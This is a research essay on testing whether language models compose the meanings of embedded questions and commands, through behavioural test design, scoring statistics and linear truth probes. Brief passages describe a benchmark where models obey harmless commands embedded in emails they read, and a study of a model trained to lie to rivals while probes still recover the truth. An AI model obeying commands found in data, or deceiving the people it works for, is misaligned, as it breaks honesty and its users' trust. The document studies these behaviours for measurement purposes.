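Tests of commands detect shortcuts from what a model does, so it is hard to interpret a model that does nothing. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) describes this problem in automatic checks of business software. If the rule is "If X, do Y" and the reply lacks Y, a judge who doesn't know whether X held can't tell a correct omission from a failure. Shergadwala left conditional rules out of his study for this reason. A test can include them if the prompt states the facts that determine whether X holds and gives the model another small task, so that the decision not to do Y is also visible.

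Each prompt could begin: "Carry out whatever I ask you to do in the note below, and nothing else. Then write DONE." The user also wrote the note, so the model doesn't have to decide whose commands to follow.

| Note | Correct | Obeys reported commands | Drops the condition | Goes by the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining. If it is raining, write LANTERN. | LANTERN, DONE | LANTERN, DONE | LANTERN, DONE | LANTERN, DONE |
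| It is not raining. If it is raining, write LANTERN. | DONE | DONE | *LANTERN, DONE* | DONE |
| It is not raining. Write LANTERN. | LANTERN, DONE | LANTERN, DONE | LANTERN, DONE | *DONE* |
| It is raining. Ann told Ben to write LANTERN. | DONE | *LANTERN, DONE* | DONE | *LANTERN, DONE* |

The last column is for a model that writes the word whenever it is raining. The first note does not separate any of these three shortcuts from composition, but it detects a model that ignores every command containing "if". The dry notes say "not raining" rather than "dry" so that a model that checks for the word "raining" will find it there too.

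For instructions with "else", the test should cover both branches. *Test, then Route* (2026) lists rules of this kind from real prompts, such as sending a message to billing if it mentions a refund and to support otherwise. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, solved one version of the task with 96.4% accuracy, so a simple rule with two explicit branches is probably too easy to distinguish between current models. Instructions with a single "if" and no "else", and reported commands, are more useful for finding errors.

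The reported command also needs a control. In *IBBench-Light* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), models read records, such as emails, that contain a reference code and a harmless command. One request asks the model to apply the command and the other asks only for the code. On 36 of these records, the very small model SmolLM2 gave the code correctly 11 times. When the researchers removed the command, it was correct all 36 times, so the command caused the errors. The equivalent control here is "Ann told Ben that the password was LANTERN". A model that writes LANTERN after this note too is just repeating the word in capitals, not obeying a reported command.

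### "Let me know if it rains"

The word "if" can introduce either an embedded question or a condition on a command. "Let me know if it rains" can mean "Let me know whether it rains", which calls for a report either way, or it can mean that a message is wanted only if it rains. The American Heritage Dictionary's *if* entry and Michigan Public's *TWTS* (2024), a radio feature about language, both discuss this ambiguity in "Let her know if she is invited". A commenter on Language Log's *Questions and conditionals* raises the more practical question of whether "Tell your doctor if you are taking any medication" requires a patient who takes none to say so.

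The two readings ask for the same thing on a rainy day, so only a dry day can separate them. The tester can add a context that forces one reading:

| What the user says first | It has rained | It has stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| I have to choose between the garden and the hall at noon, and I can't decide until I hear from you. Let me know if it rains. | Report rain | Report that it is dry |
| My washing is on the line. I'm in a meeting, so don't write for any other reason. Let me know if it rains. | Report rain | Send nothing |
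| Let me know if it rains. | Report rain | Either (record it, but do not score it) |

The prompt gives the time as noon and describes the weather. The model either writes a message or replies NO MESSAGE. A model that always sends a message gets four of the five scored cells right, and so does one that only ever reports rain.

If a model fails, the tester can remove the ambiguity with grammar instead of context. In the Language Log post, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum gives ten differences between the two kinds of "if". For example, the "if" that introduces a question can be replaced with "whether", and its clause can take "or not". The conditional "if" can combine with "only", and its clause moves easily to the front of the sentence. So "Let me know whether it rains" has only the question reading, and "If it rains, let me know" has only the conditional one. A model that handles both but not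 the original sentence can compose each meaning but has trouble choosing between them.

Starr notes in *What ‘If’?* (2014) that French, Italian, Spanish, Hebrew and Tagalog, among other languages, also use one word for both purposes. He argues that "if" raises a question in both uses and draws attention to its positive answer. This would explain why "Al is agonizing over whether Lily likes him" sounds better than the same sentence with "if". It also gives reason to expect that people who read the bare sentence will think first of rain, so the tester should collect their responses before treating a model's preference as strange.

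Researchers' prompts contain the same ambiguity. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) compared questions, statements and commands as ways of giving models the same task. One of the commands is "Tell me if you find this movie review positive." On the conditional reading, the right response to a negative review is to say nothing. The models had to choose between "yes" and "no", so this reading could not affect the scores, but it could if the models replied freely.

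### Scoring whole sets

A model should get credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly. Someone who guesses "yes" or "no" at random has a 1 in 2⁴ = 16 chance of getting all four items right. Favouring one answer does not improve those odds when two answers are "yes" and two are "no", because a guesser who says "yes" with probability p passes with probability p²(1 − p)², which is highest when p is one half.

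*IBBench-Light* shows that a model's average accuracy can be much higher than the share of records for which it gets both requests right. Qwen3-4B responded correctly to 132 of the 144 requests to apply a command and to 109 of the 144 requests for the code, an average of 83.7%. But it got both requests right for only 97 of the 144 records, or 67.4%.

Scores for sets and scores for single items are not comparable, and confusing them can make a model appear to fail at composition. GLM-5-FP8, the strongest model that Liu and colleagues tested, was right on 99.4% of instructions with one constraint and 94.9% of combined instructions. It scored only 81.8% when the test was filtered to combined instructions whose parts it had solved. The filter can hardly explain the drop, since the model had solved nearly all the parts. The lower score seems to count families of four instructions, with a family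 correct only if all four are. Since 0.949⁴ is about 0.81, scattered single errors could account for the drop. The filter can also hide failures. Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% on the filtered measure but only 64.5% on combined instructions overall. Testers who use such a filter should report how many sets pass it.

Every score also needs a margin of error. For n independent items and a proportion p correct, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model gets 80% of 400 items right, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.039, or about 4 points either way. If those items are grouped into sets of four and scored by set, there are only 100 sets, and a score of 80% has a margin of about 8 points.

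Even that is too optimistic if many sets are variations on one story, because a model that misreads the story will fail them all. The 144 records in *IBBench-Light* come from only 12 basic tasks. The formula would give Qwen's 67.4% a margin of about 8 points. Zhou and colleagues instead drew random samples of the 12 tasks, keeping all the variants of each task together, and got a range from 52.8% to 81.9%. Writing new stories therefore reduces the uncertainty more than changing the names in old ones.

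The tester should also read a sample of the raw replies. When Zhou and colleagues first tested Phi-4-mini, it kept writing after it should have stopped, and it got 0 of 144 pairs correct. After they changed the setting that determines where a reply ends, it got 62 correct.

### Invented verbs and varied wording

Current models have read countless sentences with "know" and "wonder", and probably some textbooks about them. Invented verbs defined in the prompt remove this help. For example:

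- Someone *maves* a question if they have written down its true answer.
- Someone *plims* a question if they have written down an answer to it, right or wrong.

Suppose Ann stayed and Dora wrote "Ann left" in her notebook. Then "Dora maves whether Ann left" is false and "Dora plims whether Ann left" is true. In half of the prompts, the tester swaps the two definitions, which reverses both correct answers. A model that guesses a verb's meaning from its sound, or treats every unknown verb like "know", will not reverse its answers. The definitions mention questions but not "whether", so the model still has to work out which question the clause expresses.

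The prompt should contain definitions but no solved examples. Basmov and colleagues tested their models without examples because items of the same kind share a structure that a model could copy from them. If a model fails, the tester can ask it directly whether Dora wrote down the true answer to "Did Ann leave?". A model that answers correctly has understood the story and the idea behind the definition, so its difficulty is in applying the new verb to the clause.

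The test should also vary ordinary wording. Leidinger and colleagues wrote ten questions, ten statements and ten commands as prompts, and neither questions nor commands consistently did better. Replacing "would" with "must" in a prompt lowered LLaMA 30B's average accuracy on one set of film reviews from 86% to 76%. These models are several generations old, but it takes little effort to run every set with several phrasings of "Is this sentence true in the story?" and report the spread in results.

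### People, written reasoning and action

People should take the same test as the model, with the same instructions. Basmov and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 examples for every type of inference. The majority judgement matched the expected answer in 97.55% of cases, and all three agreed in 91%, which is good evidence that the items were easy.

Three people are too few to judge a sentence that has several readings. If 60% of speakers accept a sentence and 40% reject it, three speakers chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and a majority vote would turn a real division into a single "correct" answer. With 100 people, the tester could estimate the 60% to within about 10 percentage points. The tester should then compare the proportion of people who accept the sentence with the proportion of the model's runs that accept it.

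The tester should run each item with and without written reasoning, because reasoning can change the direction of a model's errors. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT accepted more conclusions when a phrase like "We are happy that" or "I hope" came before the sentence. When it reasoned step by step, it accepted fewer after both kinds of phrase. Its accuracy rose on items where no conclusion followed and fell on almost all the items where one did. It did not distinguish properly between the two kinds of phrase with or without reasoning. A tester who looked only at the average might have concluded that reasoning had partly solved the problem.

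A model's judgement of a sentence can also differ from how it acts on that sentence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' answers to questions like "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" with the probabilities they assign to matched sentences. It concludes that models are poor at reporting what they know about language. Asking a model if "Dora knows whether Ann left" is true might therefore underestimate how well it composes meanings.

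An action version of the test avoids this by making the model use the clause. Suppose Ann stayed, Dora guarded the door, and Emil read Cem's text and is sure that Ann left. The instruction is "Give the key to the person who knows whether Ann left. Reply with a name." The right name is Dora. A model that reads "whether" as "that" will probably look for the person who thinks Ann left and choose Emil. Similarly, the commands can be given a judgement version by adding the question "Have I asked you to write LANTERN?" after each note.

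### Could a model pass by paraphrasing?

A sceptic might say that a model could pass the whole test by turning questions and commands into statements. "Dora knows whether Ann left" is equivalent to "Dora knows that Ann left or knows that she did not", so a model that handles "that" clauses well could work from the second sentence instead.

But no single paraphrasing recipe works for every verb. For "wonders", it produces the ungrammatical "Dora wonders that Ann left or wonders that she did not". A model that paraphrases correctly must already take account of how the verb and the clause combine, which is most of what the test is meant to find out. The invented verbs make it harder to rely on memorised paraphrases, as do nested sentences such as "Ben wonders whether Dora knows whether Ann left", which can be true even if Ben saw Ann go. A model that turns "Write LANTERN" into "The user wants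 me to write LANTERN" still has to write the word.

Given this objection, a pass would be evidence that the model gets the truth conditions of these sentences right, but not that it represents a question as anything other than a combination of statements. The tester can learn more by giving the model the paraphrase as a separate item. If it succeeds with "knows that Ann left or knows that she did not" and fails with "knows whether Ann left", it has trouble getting from the question to the statements. If it succeeds with both, behaviour cannot show how it represents the question, and researchers would have to look at its activations.

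### Is there a correct answer when theories disagree?

Semanticists disagree about what questions and commands mean, and the other objection is that this leaves a tester with no neutral standard for marking the answers. But the disagreement doesn't change the correct answers to most of the items above. On every theory discussed earlier, Dora knows whether Ann left if she has guarded the only door all evening.

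Where the theories differ, the tester can work out the answer under each one and score only the items on which they agree. For questions with "who", Funakura and Mineshima give formulas for three of the four readings set out earlier, taken from work by Rani Nelken and Chung-chieh Shan. The weakly exhaustive formula for "Dora knows who left" is ∀x (f(x) → □f(x)), or "for everybody x who left, Dora knows that x left". A short program can apply these formulas, and the extra condition of the intermediate reading, to each story. In the earlier example, where Ann and Ben left and Cem stayed, Finn is right about all three and so knows who left on every reading. Somebody who has heard nothing does not know who left on any reading. Both cases count towards the score because the readings agree on the answer.

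The tester reports the model's answers about the other three people as a profile. If the model usually accepts the sentence about Dora, who has no view on Cem, but not the sentences about Emil, who is wrong about Cem, or Gus, who knows only about Ann, it is applying the intermediate reading. A profile can be a mistake even when each answer in it is acceptable on its own. For example, every reading that counts Emil as knowing who left also counts Dora, so a model that consistently accepts the sentence about Emil and rejects the one about Dora is not following any of the four readings.

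The same method works for commands, and the tester can often avoid the dispute by choosing a different question. Suppose Ann tells Ben to close the window if it rains, the day stays dry, and Ben leaves it open. Theorists disagree about whether he obeyed, but they agree that he did not disobey. The tester can therefore score answers to "Did Ben disobey?" but should put answers to "Did Ben obey?" in the profile. A child who is told "Take out the trash or wash the dishes" has disobeyed on any account if they do neither, and has not disobeyed if they do exactly one. Theories differ on whether a child who does both has followed the instruction, so the tester should record that answer without scoring it.

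## What probes trained on true and false statements read, and what they leave out

Researchers who study meaning in a model's activations usually start with statements, because "true" and "false" are convenient labels for training a probe. These truth probes work well on simple facts, though their scores sometimes reflect something other than truth. They can also be run on questions and commands, but a truth probe's score cannot be the meaning of a question.

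### How a truth probe is made

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a typical method. One of their datasets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. Another has the negated versions. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model with 32 layers, and built a probe for each layer as follows:

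1. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token, the full stop. (A token is a word or other piece of text.) In this type of model, a token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point, so the last token is the only one that can reflect the whole statement. The record is a list *h* of 4,096 numbers.
2. Subtract the average list μ for the training statements, which gives *h* − μ.
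3. Multiply each number in *h* − μ by a weight and add up the results to get a score *s* = *w* · (*h* − μ), where *w* is the list of 4,096 weights. The probability that the statement is true is then σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).
4. Adjust the weights until the probabilities are close to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. This step used 1,116 statements, and the other 478 were for testing.

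A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The list *w* is the truth direction, because moving the activations along it raises the score. A simpler way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that scores every true statement above every false one has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

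### Early claims of a general truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements along a direction. Their probes worked on topics they had not been trained on. Such probes detect something the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

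The other check is whether a classifier can tell true statements from false ones by their wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without any activations. These scored close to chance on most of the datasets. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the wording classifier scored 0.50, while the published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99. In the one clear exception, a wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did almost as badly, with an accuracy of 0.07, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.55, still little better than guessing.

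Early results also suggested that a single direction was too simple. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still did better than chance. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies a plane with two directions. One follows truth whatever the sentence's form, and the other reverses when the sentence contains "not".

### Negation

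The second direction explains a failure that Poulis and colleagues found in probes trained on affirmative statements. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they systematically reversed true and false.

| Statement | True? | Score on the general direction | Score on the direction that reverses |
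|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | high | high |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | low | low |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | high | low |
| Paris is not in France. | no | low | high |

The last column shows the result of checking whether the city and the country belong together while ignoring "not". On affirmative statements this check always agrees with the truth, so the two can't be told apart using the training data. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane with two directions is a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents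 truth.

Results depend on the model as well as the layer. Bao and colleagues also tested probes trained on affirmative statements on negated ones, across six topics. The probes failed on all six for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. In a medical setting, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of data source could make a truth probe fail, but a change from formal to informal language mostly did not.

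Probes also do worse when the truth of a statement depends on several facts. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and one trained on the two-city version, which can be solved without counting, scored 0.57. Accuracy dropped as soon as the list had three cities. Longer lists also made the statements longer, so counting may not be the only cause. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

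### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes at the final colon. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes trained on plain statements also lost accuracy on the new prompts, and the drop was sharp at some layers.

A control experiment suggests that the question alone did not change how the model represents the statement. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the truth direction was again close to the one for plain statements. In two further controls, they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the command "Read the following sentence" or the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright". Both moved the direction, but less than the question with "Answer:" did. So the cue to answer seems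 to cause some of the change, and the combination of the question and the cue causes more.

At the colon, the model is about to output an answer. If the statement is true, the right answer is "yes", so a probe trained there could be detecting the upcoming "yes" rather than the statement's truth. The experiment also provides little evidence about embedded clauses, because the statement is still a separate sentence.

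### Statements that are neither true nor false

A standard truth probe gives every input a score, even when neither "true" nor "false" makes sense as a label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They generated the names from letter patterns in real ones and checked that the places did not exist. They labelled these statements "neither" because a model cannot have learned anything that supports or contradicts them.

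Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the probes abstain. They used a separate set of true and false statements to set a range of typical scores for each label, meant to cover the correct label at least 90% of the time. A new statement counted as "neither" if its score did not fall in exactly one range. If the probes were responding only to truth and falsehood, the statements about invented places should have fallen outside both ranges. But the probes often labelled them true or false with high confidence. In the plotted example, from Llama-3-8B, most of them fell inside the ranges.

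When the probe was applied word by word, it was already confident at words like "the" and "city", before the statement had made any claim. In one example that ended in a question, the probe correctly labelled a false statement "false" at its full stop, but by the question mark the label had changed to "true", with a score of 0.95. The probe also gave confident labels to parts of a sentence with no truth value. These are single examples, but they show that the same probe can give different results depending on where in the text the researcher reads its output.

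Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a replacement that uses every word and has separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". It outperformed a three-way classifier trained only on the last token in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. But its "neither" label is for missing knowledge, as with "Staakess is located in Marbate", a declarative sentence with ordinary truth conditions that somebody who knew of two such places could check. A question such as "Is Paris in France?" has no truth value even for someone who knows the answer. In the word-by-word examples, the "neither" probe did not respond to the sentence without a truth value, so it would probably not identify questions either.

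### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on statements also work on question answering, using Llama-3.1-8B and two sets of questions. They took 50 questions per subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and paired each with one right and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they had the model generate 20 answers to each question. The probes separated right from wrong answers better than chance on both sets. On MMLU, the probes trained on statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

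The researchers also put solved examples in the prompt before the question. The probe's score was almost the same whether those examples were right or wrong, so it seems to reflect the last question and answer, not the whole text.

In every case, they scored a question together with an answer. So did *Inside-Out* (2025), which trained a probe on 2,000 questions to classify the attached answer as correct or incorrect. "Is Paris in France? Yes" makes the same claim as "Paris is in France", so it can be true or false. Bao and colleagues included yes-no questions of this kind, based on short passages. "Yes" makes no claim without its question, so success on these items is some evidence that the model combines the two. It does not show what a truth probe's score on "Is Paris in France?" alone would mean.

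*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) comes closer to that case. It trained a linear readout, not a truth probe, on the model's activations for yes-no questions about cause and effect. The readout could recover the answer that the evidence supported even when the model's output was wrong. This result is about the answers to questions rather than their meanings, since someone can understand a question without knowing its answer, and the question keeps its meaning if new evidence changes the answer.

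### The truth or the answer that the task calls for

In most datasets, the true answer is also the answer the model should give, so a probe could be following either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the truth and the answer the model should give are always the same, so training a probe only on those conversations can't determine which of the two it follows.

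With rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. For example, if the probe ranks 30% of pairs correctly by the truth, it must rank the other 70% correctly by the prescribed answer. A very low score for truth is therefore a very high score for the prescribed answer, and does not show that information about the truth has disappeared.

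Jayabahu trained a version of the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B that gave rivals a false answer every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones with rivals, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have found a copy of it.

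Probes trained on conversations with allies did not always track the prescribed answer. For two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another test, two probes were applied to the same set of Llama-3.1-8B conversations. The probe trained on the prompt used in those conversations scored 0.080 for truth, while one trained on a different prompt scored 0.986. Both had scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, so a good result on ordinary data doesn't establish what a probe will track elsewhere.

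*Not One Belief* (2026) found that in conversations with the model Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten et al., 2024) found that putting a premise before a statement can change how a truth probe classifies it.

These results matter for questions because a question calls for an answer. If a truth probe gave a high score to "Is Paris in France?", it could be responding to the fact that Paris is in France or to the "yes" the model should output next, neither of which is the question's meaning.

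### Why a truth score cannot be the meaning of a question

"Whether Ann left" and "whether Ann did not leave" raise the same question under all the accounts described earlier. But "Ann left" and "Ann did not leave" are opposite statements, so a working truth probe must give them opposite scores. Suppose that Ann left, Ben stayed, and a probe scores the clause after "whether" as it would score a statement.

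| Clause | Score | Question raised |
|---|---|---|
| whether Ann left | +2 | Ann's leaving |
| whether Ann did not leave | −2 | Ann's leaving |
| whether Ben left | −2 | Ben's leaving |
| whether Ben did not leave | +2 | Ben's leaving |

The first two clauses have the same meaning but opposite scores, and the last has the same score as the first despite having a different meaning. If the score *s* depended only on the meaning of the question, *s*(whether *p*) would equal *s*(whether not *p*). But if the probe scores these clauses as it scores statements, the two scores have opposite signs. Both conditions can hold only if every score is zero.

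A supporter of truth probes might reply that a probe can treat declarative and interrogative clauses differently, perhaps giving "whether Ann left" and "whether Ann did not leave" the same score. That score might represent the truth value of the question, if one defines such a thing. In Ciardelli's logic, a question is true in a situation if knowing exactly which situation one is in would resolve it. That knowledge resolves every yes-no question, so every such question is true in every situation. Under this definition, a perfect truth probe would give "whether Ann left" and "whether Ben left" the same label, and its score would carry no information about what was asked.

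Ciardelli's logic also shows that a truth label omits part of a question's meaning. A body of information establishes a statement exactly when the statement is true in every situation the information leaves open. The question "whether Ann left" is true in all of those situations, yet information that leaves both answers open does not resolve it. No statement behaves this way, so no statement is equivalent to the question. A truth label can't show this difference because it describes one situation at a time, and the difference appears only when several are considered together.

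Two other measures treat *p* and "not *p*" alike, but neither identifies the question. One is the size of the score, ignoring its sign, which might measure how confident the model is about whether *p* is true. The other is the score along the reversing direction from the work on negation. If the model were equally confident that Ann left and that Ben left, "whether Ann left" and "whether Ben left" could have the same score on both measures.

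A truth score isn't the full meaning of a statement, since "Ann left" and "Paris is in France" can both be true but mean different things. However, a statement's truth value depends on its meaning and the facts. If a researcher varies the facts and the score always changes as it should, this is good evidence that the activations reflect the statement's truth conditions. This method cannot work for a yes-no question, because a question has no truth value that varies with the facts.

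The argument applies only to the probe's score. A model's activations may well represent what "whether Ann left" means, and a probe trained on different labels might detect that meaning.

### Commands

Commands pose a slightly different problem. "Close the window" and "Don't close the window" are different commands, so it would be fine for a probe to give them opposite scores. We need to know whether the score depends on what the command requires or on what actually happens.

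"You will close the window" and "Close the window" can have the same content under the split between force and content described earlier, which *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) also uses. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of how models interpret what speakers imply, describes an assertion as representing a state of affairs as true, and a directive, such as an order, as committing the listener to a future action.

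Suppose Ann tells Ben "Close the window" on Monday and again on Tuesday, and he closes it only on Monday. The command has the same compliance conditions on both days, and a reader can represent them without predicting what Ben will do. But a probe that separates true contents from false ones should score the content, that Ben closes the window, high for Monday and low for Tuesday. A true-or-false label also cannot represent a conditional command that is not in force, such as "If it rains, close the window" on a dry day.

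Some theories give commands truth values, but a truth probe still couldn't distinguish most commands by meaning. On Lewis's and Kaufmann's accounts, a command is true whenever the speaker uses it properly, so a perfect truth probe would label almost every genuine command "true", including both "Close the window" and "Open the window".

### What truth probes are good for

The natural defence of truth probes is that researchers built them to check claims, not to measure understanding, and so can leave questions out. *VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks computer-generated medical text against patient records, has a step for this. It instructs a language model to detect questions, giving "Is the door open?" as an example, because they cannot be true or false.

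The defence works for several uses. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used truth probes to study whether models trained on false facts treat them as true. *Social Priors* (2026) trained one probe on statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, then applied it to 15 further-trained versions of the same model. The AUROC on held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. This is good enough for comparing groups of claims, but the probe is less reliable for single claims. At a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements, it recognised only half of the true ones in the median model.

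Bao and colleagues used a truth probe to filter the model's answers on TriviaQA. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones, so the filter is useful but not sufficient on its own.

The defence covers these cases because each contains a definite claim to check. It is weaker for free conversation, where the researcher may not know where a claim begins and ends. Even if a truth probe works on a model's answers, the defence doesn't support the conclusion that the model understands the user's text. Users mostly type questions and commands, which the defence sets aside.

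### The missing test

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run a truth probe on embedded questions or reported commands, though unpublished work may exist. The closest results are the few word-by-word examples from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad and the control prompts from Poulis and colleagues. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only simple statements that relate two things, so that the labels would be clear. Bao and colleagues mention instruction-following as future work.

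A truth probe could validly test one part of this gap, because "Ben wonders whether Paris is in France" and "Ann told Ben to close the window" are themselves statements. At the end of either sentence, the probe's score should track whether the whole sentence is true. If a story establishes that Ben is wondering, replacing "France" with "Australia" should not lower the score. If the score does fall, the probe is tracking the embedded clause. The probe could be at fault, as with negation in the early layers, or the model may not have combined the clause with "wonders". Telling these explanations apart would require checking the probe on sentences that the model has been shown to interpret correctly.

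## How to build probes and interventions for questions and commands

A probe for questions and commands needs labels other than "true" and "false", and the theories described earlier provide them. The experiments on questions and commands below are proposals. The results cited come from published work on related properties, such as grammaticality.

### What to probe for

The targets get harder as more parts of the text have to be combined.

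| Target | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clause type | Dora asked whether Ann left. | The embedded clause is interrogative |
| Question raised | whether Ann left / whether Ann stayed | Same question |
| Resolution | Either Ann or Ben left, but not both. Ben left. Emil wonders whether Ann left. | The facts settle Emil's question |
| What the verb does with the question | Dora has forgotten whether Ann left. | Dora lacks the answer |
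| Compliance conditions | If it rains, close the window. (It stays dry and the window stays open.) | Not in force |
| Who is bound | Ann promised Ben to close the window. | Ann |

A probe's success at classifying clause type is weak evidence that a model composes meanings correctly, because the probe could score 100% by detecting surface cues such as a question mark, the position of "did" in "Did Ann leave?" or the word "whether". Clause type also differs from force. About half of the indirect requests that Šekrst and Karlić found in ChatGPT prompts were statements such as "I need this song translated" (51.3% in 2023 and 47.6% in 2025). A probe that labels these "declarative" is correct about clause type even if the model doesn't recognise the request.

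To probe for the question a clause raises, the tester can train a probe on pairs of clauses labelled by whether they raise the same question. Some pairs should use different words for the same question, such as "whether Ann left" and "whether Ann stayed". Other pairs should use the same words for different questions, such as "whether Ann saw Ben" and "whether Ben saw Ann". A probe that only checks whether the clauses share the same words will get both kinds wrong.

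For several of the harder targets, the tester can build sets of four sentences in which no single ingredient predicts the label.

| Target | Yes | Yes | No | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the facts settle Emil's question? | Ann left. Emil wonders whether Ann left. | Ben left. Emil wonders whether Ben left. | Ann left. Emil wonders whether Ben left. | Ben left. Emil wonders whether Ann left. |
| Does Dora have the answer? | Dora knows whether Ann left. | Dora hasn't forgotten whether Ann left. | Dora doesn't know whether Ann left. | Dora has forgotten whether Ann left. |
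| Does Ben have to close the window? | Ann told Ben to close it. | Ben promised Ann to close it. | Ben told Ann to close it. | Ann promised Ben to close it. |

Suppose a model's activations only represent the parts of each sentence separately. In the second row, a linear probe's score is then a number for the verb (*k* for "know", *f* for "forget") plus a number *n* if the sentence is negated. The two "yes" sentences score *k* and *f* + *n*, and the two "no" sentences score *k* + *n* and *f*. Both pairs add up to *k* + *f* + *n*, so the probe cannot put both "yes" sentences above a threshold and both "no" sentences below it. If it gets all four right, the activations must contain something that depends on the combination of verb and negation. The same argument applies to the other rows.

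A model may combine the ingredients without combining them correctly. In the first row, for example, it could represent only that a name occurs twice. The tester should therefore add items like the one about resolution in the first table, where the facts settle the question without stating its answer. The tester should also run the probe on an untrained copy of the model, because even a network with random weights mixes its inputs in ways that can let a probe read some combinations.

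Compliance conditions need several labels for each command. For commands such as "If it rains, close the window", the tester trains one probe for each of the four combinations of weather and window. Each probe reads the model's activations at the command's final full stop and predicts whether the command would be obeyed, disobeyed or not in force in that combination. Together, the four predictions describe what the command requires before anyone has acted on it. "Unless it stays dry, close the window" should get the same four labels, so it is a good sentence to hold out of training.

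*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) provides a useful precedent for testing who is bound. Its prompts list several names, each with a task, and a probe must recover one named person's task. A probe that detects which K tasks the prompt contains, but not whose they are, would be right 1/K of the time, so the study uses 1/K as its baseline. In a sentence about Ann and Ben, the equivalent baseline is 50%, however many names appear in the dataset. The study also runs its probes on trials where the model's own answer was wrong, which can reveal information the model had but failed to use.

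### Controls

Sentences with different labels should be as alike as possible. For clause type, the tester can pair "Dora knows who left" with "Dora knows the man who left", where "who left" describes the man instead of expressing a question. Every sentence should also be grammatical. If the tester compared "knows whether" with "believes whether", the probe could succeed by detecting the grammatical error in the second phrase.

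"If" can introduce a question or a condition, so the same sentence can be tested with both meanings. The tester trains a probe to separate "whether" clauses from conditional clauses that begin with "provided that", then applies it to the last word of "Let me know if it rains" after each context from the behavioural test. The probe should classify the clause as a question after the context about the garden and the hall, and as a condition after the context about the washing. The tester needs many contexts of each kind, with similar vocabulary, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting words like "washing".

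Another danger is that the probe itself learns the task, using the activations only to identify words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a label at random. For parts of speech, "dog" might become a preposition and "run" an adjective.
2. Relabel the whole dataset, so that "dog" has its random label wherever it appears.
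3. Train the same kind of probe on the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

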